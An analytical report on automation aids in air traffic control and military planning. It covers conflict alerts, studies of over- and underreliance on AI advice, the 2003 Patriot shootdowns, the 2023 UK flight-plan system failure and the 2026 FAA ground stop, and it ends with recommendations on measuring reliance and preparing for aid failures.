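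For some conflicts, even a perfect alert comes too late. At LaGuardia, only about 20 seconds passed between the clearance to cross and the collision, and the controller recognised the mistake unaided after eight seconds. Checking the clearance before the fire engine moved would have been more useful. The clearance to land was almost two minutes old by then, and software could have compared the two clearances without knowing where any vehicle was. For this check to work, controllers would have to enter each clearance electronically, which adds work at the busiest moments.

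### Which instruction wins

The BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, and ICAO has since adopted this rule. TCAS gets priority because it coordinates both aircraft and uses newer data than the controller's display. The crew must also never manoeuvre opposite to the instruction, since the other aircraft is probably already moving in that direction.

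The rule works only if the controller knows that TCAS has given a crew an instruction. At Überlingen, the only notice was a radio call that nobody heard, so BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way for aircraft to send these instructions to the controller's display automatically.

When stop and go instructions conflict on a runway, the rule is to stop, which causes a delay of a few seconds if the lights are wrong. Aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. Planning aids need the same kind of decision. If a conflict probe suggests a climb and a separate sequencing tool suggests a descent, the controller shouldn't have to work out during the conflict which one to believe.

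### Recording why people override an aid

Investigators couldn't establish why the Washington tower had combined its helicopter and airliner positions that day. Seven months earlier, the tower had dropped its requirement to write down the reason. The NTSB now wants supervisors to document the reason every time positions are combined.

Recording why controllers dismiss alerts would be just as useful. If managers had seen hundreds of alerts logged as "visual separation" along one stretch of river, they would have had a strong hint that the route was too close to the approach path. They could also use the log to distinguish wrong alerts from correct ones that come after the controller has acted, since the two need different fixes.

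Operators can't type an explanation while two aircraft are converging. At ten seconds each, explaining all 59 alerts in the earlier example would take almost ten minutes. Software could automatically record the alert, the tracks and any new clearance, then prompt for a reason afterwards only if no aircraft changed its path. Four or five buttons, such as "already solved", "flying apart", "visual separation" and "wrong data", would cover most cases. Managers would have to use the answers to fix the system, not to discipline people, because operators who feared discipline would soon press whichever button drew the fewest questions.

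### Showing what the system can't see

At LaGuardia and in Zurich, controllers could not easily tell whether a missing alert meant that the software had found no conflict or that it was unable to check for one. The BFU therefore recommended that each workstation show when its conflict alert has failed or is unavailable.

This is straightforward when the whole function is off, but harder when the software is running and has lost track of a few vehicles. ASDE-X had detected something on the taxiway and showed two targets on its display, but it couldn't form usable tracks. With a marker reading "untracked vehicles near runway 4, no alerts", the controller would have known to check by eye before letting anyone cross. An aircraft or vehicle that produces no signal is harder still, because the software can't report what it has never detected. At best, it can show where its coverage is known to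 be poor.

Warnings about vehicles without transponders should be visible but silent. A busy airport may have such vehicles on the field all day, and if each one set off a sound, controllers would soon ignore that alarm too. Fitting the vehicles with transponders would remove the need for most of these warnings.

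## Measuring and limiting overreliance

Managers can use a log of dismissed alerts to learn where an aid annoys its users, but not how often users accept its mistakes. To measure that, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers can build test cases with known answers, or experts can judge real decisions afterwards.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

Measuring reliance requires two figures. The share of correct advice that people accept is low when they rely on the aid too little, and the share of wrong advice that they accept is high when they rely on it too much.

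Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time and its users accept 70 percent of its wrong advice. They then follow bad advice in 7 percent of their decisions. If the same people make mistakes in 5 percent of decisions when they work alone, the aid has made their decisions worse. To benefit from it, they would have to reject more than half of its wrong advice.

As with Flyways, an overall acceptance rate can't distinguish a careful group of users from a careless one. The table compares two groups that each receive 1,000 pieces of advice from the 90 percent aid. It assumes that people who reject advice then make the wrong decision 5 percent of the time.

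| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 855 | 900 |
| Right advice rejected | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70 | 25 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30 | 75 |
| Overall acceptance | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 7.4% | 2.9% |

A person can accept advice without relying on it. If a controller has already decided to turn an aircraft left when the aid suggests a left turn, the controller would have done the same without the aid. Researchers therefore learn most from cases where the person's answer differs from the aid's, and some ask for that answer before showing the advice.

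The aid may also be wrong on cases that people find hard. If group A would have got 40 of its 70 cases wrong anyway, the aid accounts for only 30. To estimate that number, researchers have to give similar people the same cases without the aid.

When an aid misses a conflict, it gives no advice to accept or reject, so researchers count how many missed conflicts people find on their own. Failing to act because the aid gave no warning is an error of omission, and acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. Psychologists treat both as forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies.

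Small tests give only rough estimates. If testers plant 20 errors and users accept 14, the measured rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. If users accept 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 percent.

### Controllers whose conflict detector failed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-detection aid on experienced controllers in two simulator experiments based on Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than they did without it.

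The comparison with unaided work makes this good evidence of overreliance, because it rules out the possibility that the conflict was too hard to find. But one staged conflict can't show how often this would happen in daily service.

An aid can have this effect and still be worth using. Suppose controllers find 90 percent of conflicts without an aid. With one, they find 99 percent of the conflicts it flags but only half of those it misses. If the aid misses one conflict in 100, they find 98.5 percent overall. If it misses one in four, they find less than 87 percent. The aid stops helping once it misses more than about 18 percent of conflicts. Even when it misses only one in 100, controllers overlook some conflicts they would have found alone.

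### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied wrong advice on a much larger scale. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

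In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether its advice was right. They also varied whether they said it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had done well during practice were less likely to change their answers.

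Changing an answer is an imperfect measure of overreliance, since an aid is meant to help people correct mistakes. The participants also had reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone in that position may sensibly defer to an adviser described as having "extensive testing". But the advice was right only about half the time, whichever description people saw.

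In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets changed their answers to match wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

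The paper also gives these rates as 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the AI was right. Anyone comparing studies of overreliance should check which denominator each uses, since the choice can halve the result.

The cadets did no better at accepting right advice. In about 45 percent of the rounds, both groups received right advice and didn't change their answer. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is right, but the count seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of these cases. The experiment is therefore much better evidence on overreliance than on underreliance.

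It is also unclear why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. West Point teaches them about AI and military decisions, and they expect to use such tools in their careers. But they also took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. They scored 77 percent on the practice tasks, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The difference in resisting wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the study did not assign training at random, so it can't show that training caused the difference.

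### Trials with pilots and planners

Much less evidence comes from people using a realistic aid in their own job. The Air Force has not yet published how often battle managers accepted unworkable plans in its DASH trials.

A trial with pilots may fill part of the gap. According to FlightGlobal, Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an iPad assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures when something goes wrong. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through the same kinds of problem with and without it. The researchers used a simulator for failures too dangerous to try in the air. They wanted to learn how the assistant affected workload, decisions and diagnosis of ambiguous faults.

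In early 2026 they were still analysing the results, and none appear to be public. The most useful result would be what the pilots did when the assistant was wrong. For example, a warning light could mean a failed sensor or a real loss of pressure, and the assistant might bring up the sensor checklist. A pilot who follows it without looking at the other gauges may finish faster than one working from paper, which would look like a success in a trial that measured only speed.

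### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case where the ship's combat system had the right information, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgement.

Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how sixteen air traffic controllers solved simulated conflicts, then disguised the traffic and showed each controller their own solutions as advice from a machine. The controllers rejected this advice 25 percent of the time, though they accepted it more often, and answered faster, than when the advice followed someone else's style.

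*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) tested three possible explanations for controllers' reluctance to accept automated advice, including prejudice against machines, with fourteen Swedish controllers. Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other traffic problems in between so that they wouldn't recognise it. Two weeks later, software suggested either the controller's own usual solution or a colleague's.

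Inconsistency was a plausible explanation. Every controller solved the conflict in the same general way at least three times out of four, but some varied, and the researchers needed four different definitions of "the same way" to find the patterns. If the software always suggests the solution that a controller chooses three times out of four, that controller will reject it about a quarter of the time, even without any dislike of machines.

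To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the supposed source made no visible difference to what they did.

The 95 percent acceptance rate is itself a warning. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one said there was "no reason to distrust" it. Westin and colleagues had told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, so accepting all of it was safe in the simulator, but doing so would be unsafe with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

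The other nine participants, all trainees, tried two displays that showed the safe headings in different amounts of detail. They found the more detailed display easier to understand, but it made no difference to how much advice they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from.

Rejecting advice does little harm if the controller's own solution is as good. A controller can usually separate two aircraft on crossing paths in several ways, and turning one right instead of left may lose only a few seconds. A study of underreliance should therefore count only the rejections that led to a worse solution or a dangerous delay. By that standard, the well-known 25 percent rejection rate may reflect very little underreliance.

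### MAHALO

The European Union paid for a larger study of the same problem, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), which ended in 2022. The researchers wanted to know whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style, advice that comes with an explanation, or advice that does both.

Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, with usable data from 32. Each first solved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the suggestion, adjust it or change altitude instead, and the Swedish group could also reject it outright.

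The advice came in three versions, one based on the individual controller's habits, one based on the group's, and one designed to be efficient regardless of either. The software displayed each version as a line showing the new heading, either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

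Controllers did not consistently prefer personalised advice. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the efficient solution to one matching their own style, and changed its passing distance by an average of 0.5 nautical miles, compared with 1.6 for personalised advice. In one Swedish scenario, they clearly preferred the personalised and group versions.

The efficient solution differed between the two countries, which may explain much of this. In Italy it came early and aimed to have the aircraft pass about seven miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than ten. The personalised versions were also weak copies. Each controller had solved each scenario only six times, often in different ways, which was too little data to train a machine-learning model, so the researchers built the personalised versions from whatever patterns they could find.

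Explanations had no overall effect on acceptance, and in some cases controllers agreed less with the software's advice when it came with more explanation. The written explanation included the distance at which the aircraft would pass, so a controller who preferred a different distance could immediately see the difference. Controllers whose preferred distance was close to the software's generally responded as well or better when they had more information.

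The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, sensibly concludes from this that an explanation should make people more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. Designers therefore shouldn't judge an explanation by whether people accept more advice overall. MAHALO couldn't test whether explanations have this effect, because all three versions were meant to keep the aircraft apart. Including some advice that led to a loss of separation would have shown whether controllers who were given an explanation caught more of it.

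Personalisation has a similar gap. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* includes a table that describes an aid that matches the controller as "doing the right thing" and one that doesn't as "doing a strange thing". An aid that had learned a controller's bad habit would count as doing the right thing, and the controller would be especially unlikely to object. CORDIS adds that advice can steer people towards one kind of solution. For example, MAHALO's software always turned one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both a little.

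### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. A Patriot battery is a weapon rather than a planning aid, but its crew, like the users of a planning assistant, had to judge software output. They had very little time to decide whether the software was right to classify an object on the radar as hostile.

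The better documented case is that of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

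The misclassification began with software criteria that were too broad. Engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had evidence besides the symbol. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and such a failure might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had never loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

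The crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, which allowed them to fire. The inquiry found that those rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had classified it as a missile. The planners who wrote the return route for aircraft hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were.

Training made it less likely that the crew would wait. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army admitted that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to track aircraft.

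The Army had taught the crew to trust the computer, and they had no good way to check it, so it would be misleading to blame the shootdown on the crew for trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation's procedures, and not just an operator's bias, can cause people to rely too much on AI. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

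The inquiry into the second shootdown is less informative. On 2 April a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. It is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently, though their agreement may have looked like confirmation. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The crew that hit the Tornado had followed its procedures, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules might have saved the Navy pilot but not the British crew.

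Defense Science Board (2005), a review by the Pentagon's advisers, gives context for both cases. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so, which means the crews had good reason to trust the system against the threat they had trained for. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and the board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, even an error rate of one in a million would produce two misclassifications.

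The board described the system's operation as "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. Largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. More control alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the operators could already have chosen not to fire. The board also recommended fixing IFF, sharing more information between units and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and these changes would have given the operators a better reason to wait.

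A later friendly-fire inquiry gives weaker evidence about automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that, according to investigators, the officer serving as battle watch captain gave no order to stop the attack for almost five minutes after the first report of it. This finding shows that people were slow to correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that they had trusted software too much.

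### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. MAHALO found no general benefit. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to check outputs themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The best explanation is probably a short fact that the user can verify, such as "passes seven miles behind" or "lands with 1,000 pounds above reserve", rather than a fluent paragraph on why the route is sensible.

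Displays of confidence change what people do. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. The description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so it couldn't help the cadets judge the advice. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good judgement, which it would be if the description were true. An operator should display confidence only after checking it against results. About 90 of every 100 routes marked "90 percent sure" should turn out to be right. The experiments tested a general description of the adviser, so they don't show whether a separate confidence figure for each answer would help.

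Asking people to decide before they see the advice makes overreliance easier to measure, because any change of mind is visible. Both aircraft-identification studies did this, and the civilians still followed wrong advice 18 percent of the time. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so their results don't show whether deciding first reduced the errors.

Requiring battle managers to write a complete plan before seeing the software's would also take time, which would cancel the DASH tools' main advantage, speed. A battle manager could instead write down two or three facts that any good plan must fit, such as the cloud cover at the target, and then check the software's plan against them. A controller with 90 seconds before a loss of separation would not have time to do this either.

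Planting errors is the most direct way to measure overreliance in normal work. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A planning staff could do the same with deployment plans, provided the software removes every planted error before a plan reaches a crew. Planting errors in a controller's live conflict display would be too dangerous, so that test belongs in a simulator.

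Planted errors may also keep people alert, though the evidence is indirect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This complicates the measurement, because people who see many planted errors will probably be more alert than in normal work. Testers should therefore plant few errors, even though a reliable figure will then take months.

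The case for workload limits rests more on common sense than on trials. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both time pressure and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Advice also adds work, because the user has to understand it and compare it with their own idea. If a proper check takes five minutes, one planner can check twelve plans an hour. If the tool sends thirty, the planner will approve the other eighteen without a proper check. Managers can limit the number of plans sent to each planner now and measure later whether this reduces errors.

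Training on failures is the measure best supported by evidence from accidents. The Tornado inquiry criticised the lack of practice in identifying false alarms, and the West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training. General lessons about AI may be less useful. In the nine-country survey, people with moderate AI knowledge were the most likely to change their answers to match an AI's, so a short introductory course could conceivably increase overreliance. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

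A training school could test, at little expense, whether practising on an AI assistant's mistakes reduces overreliance. Half of a class, chosen at random, would practise on real mistakes made by the tool they will use, while the other half took the usual course. Instructors would then give both halves the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to score how students respond to both kinds, because students who have practised only on failures may learn to reject all advice.

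## Keeping traffic moving when the aid fails

Planners can check all of an aid's output and still depend on it, because their organisation may have taken on more work than they could do without it. When US tanker planners replaced their whiteboard with software, for example, a job for five or six people became a job for one or two. If that software failed, one planner working by hand would need at least 40 hours to produce a schedule that is due every day, even if that planner had been trained to spot the software's mistakes.

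When the aid fails, an air traffic service can hold aircraft on the ground, but it still has to handle the ones already in the air. It needs enough time, people and data to keep those flights safe while traffic falls.

### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the fullest account of such a failure. At 08:32 on a busy public holiday, the air traffic service NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints to the plan, as it normally does. NATS's software then had to extract the part of the route in UK airspace and send it to the controllers' system.

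The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, which ruled out the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan included a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

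The software calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself from the controllers' system. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Main and backup systems stop; staff start entering data by hand |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
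| 09:06 | First contact with a specialist on call at home |
| 10:43 | NATS tells Eurocontrol that it needs to restrict flights |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 an hour |
| 12:32 | Stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | First call with the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the faulty message |
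| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The software typically processed 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour. A second control centre also had terminals, but its staff had never learned to enter complete plans.

The controllers' system held data for the next four hours of flights, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. Staff therefore spent most of their time updating the data for flights already in the air. NATS told the review that even with more stored data, it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, because by then staff could no longer keep up with the changes. On the day, the restrictions took effect after nearly two and a half hours.

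Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. The authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. Some didn't get home until the end of the week. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Much of the delay came from the order in which NATS called for help. The restart came an hour and 48 minutes after the first call with the manufacturer. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 09:10, soon after the first attempt to restart the software, and the work had taken as long, it would have finished just before the restrictions began. The work might have taken longer, though, because by the time of the actual call NATS's engineers had done tests that helped the manufacturer rule out several causes.

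### Was stopping the safe choice?

NATS argued that stopping was justified because the software couldn't determine whether one flight plan was corrupt or many were, and wrong data could mislead a controller about where an aircraft was going. Stopping also set off an alarm, so an engineer would investigate immediately. The manufacturer added that discarding a message can corrupt later ones, because an airline's changes to a plan build on the original.

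These are good reasons to keep the Paris flight's data away from controllers, but weaker reasons to stop processing every other flight. The review panel concluded that the design should have dealt better with data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining such data.

With quarantine, the message switch that feeds both systems might have moved any plan that stopped them both to a separate queue, along with any later messages about the same flight. The software would then have restarted, and a member of staff would have entered that flight by hand. To deal with NATS's concern about widespread corruption, the software would have stopped completely if, say, five plans failed within ten minutes.

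The switch had a queue where staff could hold messages, but no automatic way to move a message there after repeated failures. Each time engineers reconnected the software, the switch resent the Paris plan, which stopped the software again. The engineers fixed this by moving the plan to the holding queue once the manufacturer had explained the problem. NATS later added filters to the switch to prevent the same failure.

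### Why the backup failed too

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it well against a fire or a broken disk. But both machines ran the same software, so any plan that stopped one would stop the other.

The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. The backup could also have run different software. NATS does this for radio and radar, but said that developing and testing it for flight plans would be expensive, and neither company knew of an air traffic service that did so.

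Different software could well have helped here. NATS had specified that the system must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer's programmers missed that requirement. A second team working from the same specification might have implemented it. If the specification itself had been wrong, both teams would probably have made the same mistake.

More than 15 million plans had gone through the software without triggering the fault. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in five million, which at roughly three million plans a year would still allow a shutdown every 20 months. NATS and the manufacturer maintained that testing could not reasonably have found the fault, because it needed such an unusual combination of waypoints. But a tester working from the requirement could have tried routes with the same code on both sides of the UK, although only some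 of those would have triggered the fault.

The United States had a similar problem in January 2023, when the system that distributes safety notices to pilots failed. AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights* reported at the time that the FAA had found a corrupted file in both the main and backup systems.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. The agency halted nearly all departures until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded its telecommunications network, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*.

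About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

The FAA had announced SMART's expansion to all 22 centres three days before the nationwide ground stop. On the evening of the stop, someone asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy whether the congestion forecaster was responsible. He replied, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). His reason was that SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar and flight data for controllers.

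Duffy was probably right, but his reason was incomplete and officials were still investigating. The flood was in the network that carries data to the centres. A program that collects 200 data streams could in principle overload a network without sending anything to a controller's display.

Later evidence points to network equipment. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* cited sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a more detailed account on 1 December, reported in Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They tried again on 13 November and had trouble because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line. Bedford said that a technician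 "ultimately forced it through", which started a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network.

The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network and was installing the device, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, says the device worked as configured. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's finding as preliminary. The next day, Duffy told Congress that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

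### Why timing doesn't establish cause

An agency as large as the FAA is always changing something. If it makes five notable changes a week at random times, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one falls in the three days before any given failure, even if none caused it. People noticed SMART more than a router in Arkansas because SMART was in the news.

The router was also switched on shortly before the failure, and there is other evidence against it. Investigators found excess traffic coming from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both. A device that can't configure itself may keep trying to connect, which could explain the excess traffic.

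Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that L3Harris had not explained why the flood spread across the country or how long it took to trace. Three sets of records could answer most of the remaining questions:

- network logs showing which devices sent the messages, and when each centre began to receive them
- change logs for the routers, with their settings before and after the installation
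- SMART's connection logs, showing whether it used the same network and whether its traffic rose after 10 November

Engineers could also connect the same types of router in a laboratory, without SMART, and try to reproduce the flood. If they succeeded, they would know that SMART wasn't needed to cause it. The FAA doesn't appear to have published these logs or such a test. On the public evidence, SMART is a very unlikely cause. It isn't yet clear how much the installation, the equipment and the faulty line each contributed.

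### Skills that fade or were never learned

Studies of pilots provide the best evidence on how automation affects manual skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

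If the same is true of controllers and planners, automation threatens the skills they most need, because their work consists largely of such mental tasks. But the study was small and didn't follow the pilots over time, and there seems to be little comparable research on controllers or planners. An air traffic service could collect its own evidence by having controllers work the same simulated traffic each year without the conflict probe and comparing how many conflicts they find.

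The UK review is better evidence of skills that staff never had or that will be lost when they retire. Staff at the second centre couldn't enter full flight plans because nobody had trained them to, and the most expert NATS engineer didn't recognise the fault message. The review also warns that the people who know how to maintain the old flight-plan systems will have retired by 2030. NATS once planned to replace those systems by 2015 but now aims to do so by 2030.

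Hiring more people is only a partial answer. NATS calculated that matching 80 percent of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was unjustified on both cost and safety grounds. Cost is the weaker argument, since one failure like this every seven to nine years would cost as much as the staff. But people typing hundreds of plans an hour would make mistakes, and controllers would then rely on the wrong data.

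### Preparing for a failure

**Traffic should stay at a level that controllers can manage if the aid fails.** Suppose controllers can handle 16 flights in a sector every 15 minutes with an aid and 12 without it, and traffic managers need 45 minutes to reduce the flow. If the aid fails at a busy time, up to 48 flights will arrive in that time, 12 more than the controllers can comfortably handle. The service needs to show that controllers can manage the extra flights for that long, perhaps with a second controller, or plan for fewer flights from the start. It should repeat this check whenever an aid allows it to schedule more traffic.

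The main system should have a separate fallback that doesn't share its software, or at least doesn't receive the input that caused the failure. The fallback can be much simpler. A program that handled only ordinary routes and left the rest to people might have kept most UK flights moving. A military staff could keep a dated copy of the latest airspace order on computers that work without the planning software.

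**Staff should practise working without the aid**, in exercises that include engineers, managers and airlines as well as controllers. During the UK failure, staff couldn't easily verify the specialist's login, the telephone conference system couldn't handle the number of callers, and no single person was in charge of the response. A realistic rehearsal could have exposed all three problems. The panel recommended regular rehearsals across the industry, and noted that the report on a 2014 NATS failure had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

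These exercises should also settle when to warn airlines. NATS told Eurocontrol about the 2023 failure more than two hours after it began, and some regional airports learned of it from BBC News. Airlines wanted earlier warnings, even of problems that might soon disappear, while NATS feared that such warnings would cause disruption. As with conflict alerts, earlier warnings mean more false alarms. A message such as "possible restrictions from 11:00, next update at 09:30" would at least let an airline prepare without cancelling flights.

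The procedure for withdrawing the aid needs to be tested. Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch it off, and everyone needs to know what happens to the plans it has already made. If a route optimiser fails at noon, its 11:55 plan may still be usable for a while, but every display should show that the plan is no longer being updated. Similarly, if a new device fails to configure itself, installers should remove it and restore the old settings, preferably at night, when a mistake would affect fewer flights.

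The aid should reject a bad input without stopping work on the rest. Testers should feed it duplicate names, impossible times and missing fields, and confirm that it sets aside the faulty item, alerts a person and carries on. A load planner that receives a pallet weight of zero should refuse to approve that aircraft but keep working on the others. The service also needs to limit the workload of the people who handle rejected items. If they can enter 60 flights an hour and the software rejects 100, the service must start reducing traffic before the queue grows.
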